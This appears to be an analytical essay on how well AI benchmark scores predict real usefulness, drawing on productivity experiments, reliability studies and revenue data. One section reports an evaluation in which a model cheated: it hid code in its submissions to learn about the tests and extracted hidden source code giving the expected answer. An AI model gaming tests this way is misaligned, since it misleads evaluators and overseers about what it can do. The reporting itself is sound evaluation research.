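The faulty tests also matter for METR's study, because they reject some patches that deserve to pass. The 59.4% amounts to 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems, or about 16%. METR found one such problem among 27, but that sample is too small to rule out a true rate of 16%. If the models had failed all of these problems, but maintainers would have accepted their patches as often as those that passed, METR's gap would shrink from 24 points to about 15. Overly strict tests can therefore offset some of the inflation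 from lenient ones, though in METR's sample the lenient tests had the larger effect.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. Its tasks are longer and more realistic, and OpenAI found less contamination in it. Within eight months, the best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3%. Then OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reported a second audit and estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken, and OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. An investigation led by AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, identified 200 broken tasks, and a separate review by engineers identified 249.

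If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that passed all the sound tasks and no others would score 70%. A model that scored 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some of those passes may have been incomplete fixes, since the engineers found that the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks was that the tests checked too little. Others may have come from guessing or remembering what the tests required. Either way, we can't tell from the 57-point rise how much better models became at software engineering.

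### When a model cheats during the test

A model can also cheat while taking a test. In June, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found that the model cheated at a higher rate than any public model METR had run in the same harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods the task forbids. In one case, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the tests it would have to pass. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

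The estimated time horizon depends enormously on how METR treats these attempts.

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The lowest and highest estimates are more than four doublings apart because METR estimates the horizon from how the success rate falls as tasks get longer, and only a few tasks are long enough to show where a strong model starts to fail. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the tasks take people between a few minutes and a day, so 270 hours is far beyond anything METR tested. Discarding the cheating attempts leaves no data for several of the most informative long tasks.

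METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust. It used other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to judge that the model wasn't far ahead of its competitors. OpenAI had to approve the post under its agreement with METR, though METR says this didn't change its conclusions.

Counting cheating as failure seems the best of the three for predicting usefulness at work, because a customer can't use a program that only appears to work. But a model that takes a shortcut might have been able to do the task properly, and METR thinks the wording of its instructions affects how often models cheat. An employer who gives clearer instructions or checks for shortcuts might get much more useful work from the same model. The time horizon therefore measures a mixture of what the model can do and what it tends to do, and the two could change at different rates.

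### Training aimed at evaluations

Scores can overstate usefulness even if no model has seen the answers or cheated. Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs the AI company SSI, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in a 2025 interview, *Ilya Sutskever*, that he finds it confusing that models do so well on hard evaluations while their economic impact is far behind. He gives the example of asking a model to fix a bug. The model introduces a second bug, and when the user points that out, it brings back the first.

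One of Sutskever's explanations concerns reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training makes highly graded behaviour more likely. Developers choose the tasks, and he has heard that all the companies have teams that create new ones. He thinks developers inadvertently take inspiration from evaluations because they want good scores when they release a model. If models are also bad at transferring what they learn to other tasks, scores would rise much faster than usefulness.

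Sutskever compares two students. One practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best. The other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Patel agrees that the second will probably have the better career, and Sutskever says models are like the first student, only more so. He offers this as a possible explanation and gives no data on how companies choose their training tasks.

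Patel suggests that developers could train models on a wider range of tasks, including ones that reward judgement about what to build, or look for training methods that help a model apply what it learns from one kind of task to others. Realistic benchmarks would help with the first approach, because a developer that trains its model on tasks like those in GDPval will at least teach it to produce documents that professionals want.

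Realistic tasks don't protect a benchmark from a model that memorises answers or learns to exploit the grader. SWE-bench Verified used real bugs from real projects, which were easy to memorise because they were public. Private tasks protect better against memorisation, and OpenAI cites GDPval as an example, although 220 of its tasks are public. FrontierCode uses a language model to judge code quality, so a model could learn to write code that scores well with that judge but annoys maintainers.

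Realistic tasks help a lot if the model learns to do them properly, because the skill is useful even if it doesn't transfer. METR's study offers a little encouraging evidence. The main improvement from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 was in code quality, which the tests in SWE-bench Verified don't reward. Training must have improved something the benchmark didn't measure, though we don't know whether the improvement transferred from coding tasks or came from separate work on quality.

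A better test would compare a model before and after its developer trains it on tasks like those in FrontierCode. Maintainers of projects that supplied none of the tasks could review patches from both versions without knowing which was which. If the acceptance rate rose about as much as the score, optimising for the benchmark would have produced useful skill. Until somebody does this, it seems reasonable to expect developers to waste less effort optimising for realistic benchmarks than for exams, but not to expect scores on the realistic benchmarks to stay reliable for long.

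### Average success and repeated success

Even an accurate score usually reports only average success, and two agents with the same average can be very different to work with. Suppose a steady agent always succeeds on the same 60% of tasks and fails on the rest, while an erratic agent has a 60% chance of success on every task. If each agent tries every task five times, the results look like this.

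| | Average success | At least one success in five attempts | Five successes in five attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady agent | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Erratic agent | 60% | 99% | 8% |

A user can learn which tasks to give the steady agent and then stop checking its work on them. The erratic agent is useful if she can easily recognise a good result and try again when she doesn't get one, as with code that has thorough tests. Otherwise she has to check everything it produces.

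Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measure this difference with the formula

consistency = average over tasks of (2p − 1)²

where p is the share of attempts at a task that succeed. The steady agent scores 1 and the erratic one 0.04. With only five attempts per task, luck raises the measured values, and an agent that succeeded half the time on every task would score about 0.2 on average.

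The researchers tested 15 models released between March 2024 and May 2026, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and ran each task five times. The tasks came from GAIA, a set of questions for general-purpose assistants, and τ-bench, in which an agent handles a simulated airline customer's requests. They used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24.

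They also tested whether agents coped with reworded instructions, technical faults and changes in data formats. After each task, they asked the agent how confident it was and compared its answer with the result. Their overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness to these changes and how well the agent predicted its own success. They report safety separately, so that a good average can't hide a rare but disastrous action.

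Overall reliability improved only slightly over the 24 months, while accuracy rose much more. Reliability rose moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Agents that could solve a task often didn't solve it on every attempt, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Many models still did worse when the same instructions were worded differently.

Recent models' stated confidence is closer to their actual success rate than earlier models' was, and they break fewer rules, such as those on refunds or checking a customer's identity. But an agent that succeeds on 70% of tasks can report 70% confidence on every task, which matches its success rate without showing which tasks it failed. On GAIA, agents became no better at distinguishing their successes from their failures, and some of the most recent models were worse at it.

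The overall score rose slowly partly because of how Rabanser and colleagues constructed it. Two ninths of it measure how well models handle technical faults and format changes, which most already did almost perfectly, so those measures had little room to improve. Another two ninths measure whether the agent takes similar steps and uses similar resources each time, which many customers wouldn't care about. Only one ninth measures whether the agent gets the same result each time. However, all models still scored low on that measure, so the main finding doesn't depend entirely on the weights.

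The evidence is still limited to two benchmarks, with one harness for each. Rabanser and colleagues also corrected a mistake in how an earlier version of their paper calculated consistency. They didn't measure any real-world outcome, so we don't know whether reliability predicts impact better than average success does.

A passing score may overstate how much usable work a model can do, at least for some uses. In an earlier interview with Patel, Sutskever said that if language models had created little economic value by 2030, which he thought unlikely, his explanation would be their lack of reliability. Rabanser and colleagues argue that the importance of reliability depends on whether a person checks the work. Coding assistants became popular despite being unreliable because programmers can discard bad suggestions. When an agent issues refunds by itself, nobody checks its decisions first.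 If it succeeds on 90% of requests and fails unpredictably on the rest, it may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable on its own.

Average scores may therefore predict the value of assistants quite well but the value of unattended agents badly. Some newer benchmarks collect the data needed to check this. APEX-Agents, for example, averages eight attempts per task. An agent with a 75% chance of success on each attempt would succeed all eight times on only 10% of tasks. If Mercor published the share of tasks each model completes on all eight attempts alongside its average, researchers could test which is more closely related to whether firms let agents work unsupervised.

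## What happens when people use the systems at work

Most people who use AI at work use it as an assistant, not as an unattended agent. They can correct a model's mistakes, but they can also make good output worse or spend more time checking it than the model saves them. Benchmarks that test a model alone don't measure these effects, so a model with a higher score could help people more or less than the score suggests.

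### Faster work with newer models

Merali's experiments with randomly assigned models are the closest thing to a direct test. For the 2025 experiment with consultants, data analysts and managers, he recruited most participants through Prolific, a website for finding study participants, and screened out about 90% of applicants. Their tasks took 26 minutes on average and included evaluating supplier contracts and working out whether a statistical test supported a conclusion. Participants earned $15 for an acceptable result, and another $15 if an experienced professional in their field rated it at least 5 out of 7.

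Having any of the thirteen models made a big difference. Base pay per minute rose from $0.69 to $1.24 because people finished sooner, and the average grade rose from 3.3 to 3.9. Having a newer model made a smaller difference, cutting task time by about 8% for each year of progress. The p-value is about 0.04, which implies a 95% confidence interval from just above zero to about 15%. The estimate may also be too high. It probably includes some of the benefit of having AI at all, because Merali coded the group without AI as if it had a model from November 2022.

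Task time fell by 10.7% a year on tasks that mainly involved analysis and writing. On tasks that Merali calls agentic, such as making a project timeline in a spreadsheet and emailing it, it fell by 4.8% a year. The 4.8% isn't statistically distinguishable from zero, but that doesn't show that the two rates differ. Earnings are better evidence that AI helped less with agentic tasks overall. Access to a model raised total earnings, including bonuses, by $1.58 a minute on the analytical tasks and $0.34 a minute on the agentic ones, a difference that is significant at the 5% level.

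However, the participants had text chatbots with little access to other software, so they had to do the spreadsheet work and the emailing themselves. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about agents that can operate a spreadsheet, which APEX-Agents and similar benchmarks test.

### Why better answers didn't become better work

Merali also had graders mark the answers that models produced on their own for the analytical tasks. These grades rose by 0.51 points for every tenfold increase in the computing power used to train the model. Training compute grew about sixfold a year in his sample, so grades rose by roughly 0.4 points a year. The best models scored above 6, while people without AI averaged 3.5.

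People who worked with a model scored about 4.35, whichever model they used. They improved the drafts of weak models and made the drafts of strong ones worse. In this experiment, models that were better by any reasonable standard didn't lead to better finished work.

Merali suggests that people can improve only on work that is slightly better than their own, and that they settle for a fixed standard of quality. But it would be odd to settle for 4.35 when a grade of 5 doubled the pay. A participant with one of the best models could usually have earned the bonus by submitting the model's answer unchanged. Perhaps people didn't recognise how good the answer was. They may also have rewritten it to be safe, because Merali didn't pay for work that looked as if a bot had done it.

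If people can't recognise good work, better models won't raise quality until firms let the models work with less interference. If people were only trying to look honest, the problem might disappear in an office where everyone knows that staff use AI. In either case, GDPval would be a better guide for a firm that sends out a model's documents after a light check than for one whose staff rewrite them.

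Quality did improve in Merali's earlier experiment, in which 300 professional translators completed 1,800 tasks. A tenfold increase in training compute made them 12.3% faster and raised their grades by 0.18 standard deviations. The gains were four times larger for less skilled translators. That fits the idea that people benefit most from a model that is better than they are, but not the idea that they lower the quality of its work to their own level.

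Merali extrapolates from the 2025 results to a rise of about 20% in US productivity over ten years, which seems too high even on his own assumptions. He uses a formula from the economist Daron Acemoglu that multiplies the share of tasks AI affects (19.9%), the saving in labour costs on those tasks, and labour's share of costs (57%). He enters a productivity gain of 175% as the saving, but costs can't fall by more than 100%. Someone who becomes 175% more productive needs 64% less time per task, and entering 64% gives a productivity rise of about 7%.

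### METR's two experiments with developers

Merali chose the tasks in his experiments, but METR let experienced open-source developers pick tasks from their own projects, then randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. Its first experiment ran from February to June 2025 with 16 developers, according to the programmer and blogger Willison. In the second, which began in August 2025, ten of the same developers and 47 new ones worked on more than 800 tasks (METR, 2026).

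| | Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| From August 2025, returning | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| From August 2025, new | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Neither of the later estimates is clearly different from zero, but the change since early 2025 is probably more than chance. Tasks took 1.19 times as long with AI in the early experiment and 0.82 times as long for the returning developers in the later one. The ratio is 0.69, with a 95% interval from about 0.5 to 0.95 if we treat the two estimates as independent. This is a rough check because it compares ten developers with the original 16.

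METR nevertheless considers the second experiment unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part. Among those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One developer avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

An experiment can understate how much time AI saves if developers hold back the tasks where it would help most. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take her ten hours alone. AI would save 10% of the time on seven of them and 90% on the other three, so the average saving is 34%. If she holds back those three, the experiment will measure a saving of 10%. Random assignment doesn't correct this, because it makes the comparison fair only for the tasks she submits.

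METR thinks the later results probably understate the real speed-up. It had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have driven away people who would otherwise have put up with working without AI. Some developers worked on something else while an agent ran and found it hard to say how long each task had taken. Some were less likely to finish a task when they couldn't use AI, and one finished none of those tasks.

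The two experiments are evidence that AI became more useful to this kind of developer during 2025, but they are much weaker evidence that the gap between benchmarks and reality is closing. Benchmark scores rose over the same months, so we would expect AI to become more useful even if the gap stayed the same. The gap shrank only if the benefit grew faster than the scores, which is hard to check without a common unit. The experiments also didn't assign particular models, so they can't show whether higher-scoring models helped more.

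### What METR did next

METR listed several ways to improve its study design. It could run shorter experiments with higher pay, so that fewer people refuse to work without AI. It could give everyone the same fixed tasks, which would stop developers from holding tasks back but would be less realistic than letting them choose. Or it could assign each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing. Developers would then hold back fewer tasks, but even more of them might refuse to take part.

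For its next published study, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers and academics, between February and April 2026 about how much AI had changed their work. It asked separately about speed and value, because people may use AI for things they wouldn't otherwise have bothered to do. For example, a researcher might build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of a week, but find that it hardly matters to her project.

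The median respondent to METR's survey reported working three times as fast with AI. The median reported gain in the value of their work was between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on how METR phrased the question. Respondents put their gain in value at 1.3 times for March 2025 and expected 2.5 times for March 2027.

There are good reasons to discount these figures. In METR's first experiment, developers overestimated the effect of AI on their time by 40 percentage points on average. The survey's respondents recalled a gain for March 2025, a period when that experiment found a slowdown, though most were different people doing different work. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied. METR also examined seven respondents who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. It could see the public output of two of them and is confident that both exaggerated.

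The survey suggests that the benefit is growing, and respondents may well be right about the direction. But they were comparing the present with their memory of a year earlier, and many had probably read about AI's progress in the meantime.

### A company that set out to double its output

Company records don't depend on people's memories, and they can cover people who would refuse to work without AI. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed code change that a developer submits for review. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at the company from January 2024 to April 2026.

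The company reached its target in the tenth month. Active developers submitted an average of 44.3 pull requests in April 2026, 2.09 times the early 2025 average of 21.2 a month. By the company's own measure, the increase was 2.31 times.

AI probably didn't cause the whole increase in output. He et al. used a difference-in-differences design to compare developers who began using AI with their coworkers in the same months. Their main estimate is that AI use multiplied output by 1.46, which is about half of the overall increase on a logarithmic scale. Two stricter methods put the average effect at only 14% and 18%, and the 18% isn't statistically significant. He et al. argue that those methods understate an effect that grows with use. That's plausible, but developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it, so the true figure remains uncertain.

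The extra pull requests seem to be real work. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, whereas it would have shrunk if developers had been splitting their work to meet the target. New features and bug fixes grew faster than routine maintenance. Developers also worked about one more day a month, which explains at most a fifth of the gain.

Starting to use AI raised output by 44% in projects created since 2022 but by only 12% in older ones, and the 12% could be due to chance. This might explain part of the difference from METR's first experiment, whose developers worked on more mature projects than the people METR recruited later. It also suggests that one benchmark score can't predict the effect on all of a company's programming, even if the benchmark's tasks are realistic.

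The study offers only weak evidence on whether better models lead to more output. Output rose as Anthropic released three new models, but developers were also using AI more every month. When He and colleagues tested a made-up release date in August 2025, they found as large an effect as for the real releases.

### From code to finished software

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) provide better evidence on model releases and follow the work further towards the customer. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer from exactly one year earlier, because a current developer who seemed not to use AI might have been using it privately.

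Among people who adopted Claude Code within three weeks of its release, the tool's effect on output fell and then levelled off while Opus 4 and 4.1 were Anthropic's best models, and rose sharply after Opus 4.5 came out. There was no such rise among early users of GitHub's autocomplete tool, whose underlying model stayed the same throughout the period. The timing suggests that the new model caused the sharp rise, since practice usually has a gradual effect. But practice could still explain some of the increase, because these developers gained experience as the models improved.

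The effects generally shrink between writing code and releasing a product. The next table shows the change 21 to 30 weeks after adoption, for autocomplete and for agents that work under a developer's supervision. A commit is a set of changes that a developer saves together, and a release is a version packaged for users.

| Output per developer | Autocomplete | Supervised agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% |
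| Files changed | +51% | +187% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% |

The study's headline figures are increases of 180% in commits and 30% in releases. Demirer and colleagues got them by adding the effects of successive kinds of tool, which they measured on different groups of developers. The 180% also includes commits by agents that work unsupervised, while the 30% leaves those agents out because they can't release software themselves. So no group of developers increased its commits by 180% and its releases by 30%. However, the effect shrinks just as clearly within each column of the table.

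People may adopt a tool just when they are about to be busy, which would make any tool look effective. Demirer and colleagues checked this with Docker, a software-packaging tool unrelated to AI. Developers who adopted it made 23% more commits, so timing could explain part of the 109% increase for supervised agents, but probably not most of it. The autocomplete result roughly agrees with randomised trials. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* reports that, across three field experiments with 4,867 developers, those using an autocomplete tool completed 26% more tasks, with a standard error of 10 points.

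The figures for releases are the weakest in the table. They cover only developers who had released something in the weeks before they adopted the tool, and they differ a lot between tools. Releases rose by 29% for developers who adopted Claude Code, but hardly changed for those who adopted OpenAI's Codex or GitHub's supervised agent.

Demirer and colleagues also looked at whether people used the new software, using app store data on all new apps rather than those of the developers in the table. Apple's store received between 30,000 and 50,000 new apps a month from 2023 to early 2025, and about 100,000 in April 2026. Total use of new apps in their first three months, measured by ratings or downloads, didn't rise in any of the stores. The researchers can't tell whether the extra apps are worse or whether people have no more time and attention to give them.

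They say they can rule out that the new apps serve people with unusual needs, because the share of new Apple apps with fewer than ten ratings rose from about 79% to 86%. That conclusion seems too strong. If the number of new apps doubled while the share with at least ten ratings fell from 21% to 14%, the number of such apps would still have grown by a third.

The table also gives reason for caution about measuring progress in lines of code. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, cites Anthropic's report that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. He argues that if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, coding agents must have more than doubled the effective output of Anthropic's researchers. Others at METR disagree. The developers in the table who adopted supervised agents changed more than eight times as many lines as before,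 but their releases rose by only 20%. Research isn't the same as releasing software, but Kwa's conclusion depends heavily on his assumption that the code is as good and as concise as before.

### How bottlenecks limit the total gain

A simple formula explains why such large gains in coding can have such small effects on finished products. Suppose AI makes a share s of a job k times as fast, and the rest takes as long as before. A job that took one hour now takes (1 − s) + s/k hours, so the worker gets through

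1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

times as much work. If writing code is 30% of a developer's job and AI makes it five times as fast, she gets through 1.32 times as much. If AI makes it 50 times as fast, the figure rises only to 1.42. Even if code took no time at all, it would be 1.43, because she would still have to do the other 70% of the job.

| Share of the job sped up (s) | 5 times as fast | 50 times as fast | Instant |
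|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.32 | 1.42 | 1.43 |
| 0.5 | 1.67 | 1.96 | 2.00 |
| 0.9 | 3.57 | 8.47 | 10.00 |

The formula can't produce a slowdown like the one METR measured, because it leaves out the time people spend writing instructions, waiting and checking the results. If AI made 30% of the work five times as fast but tasks still took 19% longer overall, this added time must have equaled 43% of the original time. Better models could therefore help by needing less supervision, even if they wrote code no faster.

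Demirer and colleagues use a more general version for each step between code and release. If output at one step grows by a factor of A, output at the next step grows by

(θA^ρ + 1 − θ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

where θ is how strongly the next step depends on the one before it, and σ is how easily extra output from the earlier step can replace human effort. With a σ of 0.5, this is the same expression as the simple formula, with θ in place of s and A in place of k. Their best estimates are 0.75 for θ and 0.25 for σ. The low σ means that a pile of extra code is a poor substitute for somebody's time spent reviewing it.

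With these values, the increase in code from autocomplete raises releases by about 9% after passing through five steps. Even an infinite amount of code would raise releases by less than 10%. The model is stylised, with two numbers fitted to five data points and the same values assumed at every step. But if it's even roughly right, a benchmark that measures only how well an AI writes code would soon stop predicting how much software people release, however realistic its coding tasks were.

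### When firms reorganise the work

However, s isn't fixed, and in the last table, raising it from 0.3 to 0.5 does more than making the coding instant. The data from GitHub suggest that s has begun to rise. The model fitted to autocomplete assumes that supervised agents only help with writing code, so it predicts that they would also raise releases by about 9%, but the actual increase was 20%. Demirer and colleagues think agents have started to help with later steps, such as preparing pull requests, and that the gap between coding and releases may narrow as agents take on more.

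Firms can also change their workflows. In *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, Eastwood reports Demirer's view that companies still use workflows from before AI. Demirer suggests using smaller teams, which need less coordination, and moving people from writing code to merging, releasing and maintaining it. Companies could also use AI to cut the time staff spend on approvals and meetings.

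The company that He and colleagues studied shows how this might work and what the drawbacks might be. The number of pull requests more than tripled while the number of reviewers grew by only half, so each reviewer had twice as many to review. The company responded by giving much of the reviewing to AI. The share of pull requests with an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%, while the share with any human review fell from 89% to 68%. The share that received a written comment from a human reviewer also fell, from 39% to 21%.

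The increase in s was real if the missing human reviews were unnecessary, but if they would have caught serious problems, the company only postponed some of the work. He and colleagues found no rise in the share of changes that developers later reversed, and developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature after merging AI-written code. These measures are coarse, as He and colleagues acknowledge, and could miss security holes or code that gradually becomes harder to maintain. There's reason to worry, because maintainers in METR's study rejected about half of the AI patches that had passed automated tests.

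Money could also become a constraint. Spending on Claude Code at the company rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month between July 2025 and April 2026, and spending per pull request rose more than tenfold. The spending per developer is still small next to an engineer's salary, but the formula for s and k doesn't include it.

Reorganisation would also affect how well benchmarks predict impact. Suppose one model does its share of the work, s, five times as fast as before, and another does it 50 times as fast. If s is 0.3, people with the faster model get through only 8% more work than people with the slower one, which would be hard to detect in most experiments. If s is 0.9, they get through 2.4 times as much. The same benchmark could therefore be nearly useless for predicting output at one firm and very informative at another, and it could become more informative over time even if the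 test stayed the same.

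## Benchmark progress compared with adoption, revenue and employment

Results from one firm may be unusual, so this section also compares benchmark progress with figures for whole companies and countries. Revenue, adoption and employment depend on many things besides the quality of AI models, so they are better evidence that something changed than of why it changed.

The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines dozens of tests into one number, is the most convenient measure of benchmark progress. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) places GPT-5, released in August 2025, at 150. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives 166 for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. The increase works out to about 15 points a year, close to the average pace since 2024. Epoch AI found that progress sped up when reasoning models arrived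 in 2024, but mainly in mathematics and programming, where developers can check answers automatically.

### How fast revenue has grown

*An update on AI’s most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that OpenAI's run rate, its recent revenue extrapolated to a full year, rose from $13 billion in August 2025 to over $40 billion a year later. Anthropic's rose from $1 billion to $9 billion during 2025 and reportedly reached $65 billion by the end of July 2026. You and Bye also combine the two companies' run rates, because Anthropic started behind OpenAI and overtook it.

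| Period | Combined run rate | Growth at an annual rate | Growth per index point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $2.1 billion to $6.5 billion | 3.1 times | 8% |
| 2025 | $6.5 billion to $30 billion | 4.7 times | 11% |
| January to August 2026 | $30 billion to $105 billion | 7.5 times | 14% |

The last column assumes that the index rose by 15 points a year throughout. By this measure, revenue rose faster over time while the index rose at a fairly steady rate, so revenue didn't fall further behind test scores. However, a point on the index doesn't represent a fixed amount of progress, so later points may simply reflect bigger advances.

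The two series are also weak evidence on whether the index predicts revenue. Across the four dates in the table, the logarithm of combined revenue has a correlation of 0.99 with the date. Any benchmark that rose steadily would therefore seem to predict revenue almost perfectly, which is an extreme case of release-date confounding.

Anthropic's revenue growth slowed in the third quarter of 2026. Revenue was $11.6 billion in the second quarter and $17 billion in the third, according to the stock market filing described in Nolan's *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). Quarterly growth fell from 144% to 47%. The increase also shrank in dollars, from $6.9 billion to $5.4 billion, based on the first-quarter revenue of about $4.7 billion implied by the nine-month total of $33.24 billion in The National's *Anthropic reports $17bn in Q3 revenue before supersized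 IPO* (2026). Price cuts and discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, but growth would still have slowed to about 51% without them.

OpenAI's figures are less reliable because the company is private. Its third-quarter revenue was $10 billion, nearly 50% more than in the second quarter, according to an unnamed source in The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). If that's right, the two companies' combined revenue grew by about 47% in the quarter. At that rate, it would grow 4.7-fold in a year, the same as in 2025.

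OpenAI's growth then seems to have stopped. Unnamed sources in a Wall Street Journal report, carried by Hindustan Times as *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026), put its annualised revenue at about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier and nearly 20% below its internal outlook. This conflicts with Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, whose sources put annual recurring revenue at nearly $70 billion in late September. The lower figure is more credible because OpenAI's chief financial officer said publicly that the company ended the third quarter close to $50 billion, and quarterly revenue of $10 billion is only $40 billion a year.

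The sources may also have used different definitions. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*, notes that a run rate is an informal measure, which a company can extrapolate from a quarter, a month or even a day. A fast-growing company's run rate can be far above its revenue for the year. Business Standard's *Anthropic's Q3 revenue jumps to $16.8 billion ahead of planned IPO* puts Anthropic's 2025 revenue at about $4.6 billion, which was half of its run rate that December.

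Comparing revenue between the companies is even harder. You and Bye explain that when a customer buys through a cloud provider, OpenAI counts only its own share of the payment, while Anthropic counts the whole amount.

### Why revenue isn't the same as benefit

Revenue measures what people are willing to pay. Someone who pays $20 a month for a chatbot presumably expects at least $20 of benefit, but the actual benefit could be nothing or $2,000. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) reports that OpenAI told investors it had about 100 million paying customers, or 8.5% of weekly users. Subscription revenue therefore leaves out any benefit to the other users, who number more than a billion. Advertisers pay ChatGPT some money for these users' attention, but that revenue doesn't measure how much the users benefit from the answers.

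A better model can reduce revenue. OpenAI charges developers 20% less per token (a small unit of text) for GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, than for GPT-6 Astra, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that the new model scored 6.2 points higher on GDPval v2, its internal follow-up to GDPval, while producing 22% fewer output tokens. For work like this, a developer would pay about 62% (0.80 × 0.78) as much as before for the output on each task, so she would have to run about 60% more tasks for OpenAI to earn the same amount from that output.

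Revenue also depends on computing supply, since a company can't sell answers it doesn't have the chips to produce. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter, and this spending is growing about fourfold a year, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Nolan reports that Anthropic bought some of its capacity under short-term commitments, which cost significantly more than its long-term deals. Anthropic probably wouldn't have paid that premium unless it expected more demand than its existing capacity could serve. If so, its revenue depended partly on when it could get more chips, and a higher benchmark score alone might have added very little.

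Low prices can also inflate demand. OpenAI's adjusted operating margin was −109% in the third quarter, PYMNTS reports, so the company spent about $2.09 for every dollar of revenue. Much of that spending may be investment in future models, but customers might buy considerably less if prices had to cover the full cost.

### A better score without higher sales

GPT-6.2 Astra seems to be a clear case of a higher score failing to raise revenue. It scored 5 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis's general index, which put it second among all models. Yet Hindustan Times largely blamed OpenAI's flat revenue on the model's lacklustre debut.

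The dates don't fit that explanation well. OpenAI released the model on 17 November, but revenue had been flat since the end of September. Even if customers hated the model, their reaction had less than two weeks to affect the November figure. Competition and price cuts could explain more of the stall. Sales also surged after the launch of GPT-6 in September, which supports a link between scores and revenue, but the November model came too late to test that link.

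Early reactions to GPT-6.2 suggest that a general index can miss differences in how well models do a particular kind of work. Forlini quotes a tester who hated parts of the model and wouldn't recommend it over Claude Opus 5.5 for coding, although Opus 5.5 scores lower on the Artificial Analysis index. This is only one person's opinion, but customers who pay for one kind of work have little reason to care about an average over many kinds.

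Lee finds a similar difference between GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Astra leads 166 to 164 on the overall Epoch index, but Fable leads 167 to 164 on software engineering. Anthropic overtook OpenAI in sales partly because of its coding tool, so a coding index might track revenue better than a general one. With only two companies, though, an index chosen at random would have an even chance of ranking them correctly.

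A better test would use many models that were on sale in the same months. A researcher could fit an equation such as

log(share) = a × score + b × log(price) + company effect + month effect

where share is a model's share of all spending or usage in a given month. The month effect removes growth in the whole market, and the company effect removes lasting advantages such as a famous brand. What remains is mostly whether a company gains customers when its new model outscores its rivals' models at a similar price. The researcher would fit the equation once with an exam such as GPQA and once with an economic benchmark such as GDPval, and check which one predicts the shares of models that she had left out.

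Forlini cites figures from OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models, as evidence that Google's new Neon model is gaining market share. Developers can switch models easily on OpenRouter, so their choices should respond quickly to quality. For the same reason, their choices may not represent those of customers with long contracts, such as a bank that has signed for three years.

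### How many firms use AI

Every two weeks, the US Census Bureau asks about 200,000 businesses whether they have used AI in the last two weeks. The share that said yes rose from 17.3% in mid-November 2025 to 21.8% in late July 2026 and 24.6% in early October, according to the table in Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. The increase was 1.8 points in the first 18 weeks, 2.7 points in the next 18 and 2.8 points in the last 10, so adoption seems to be speeding up. The results are noisy, though, and in early February the share fell by 1.4 points between one survey and the next.

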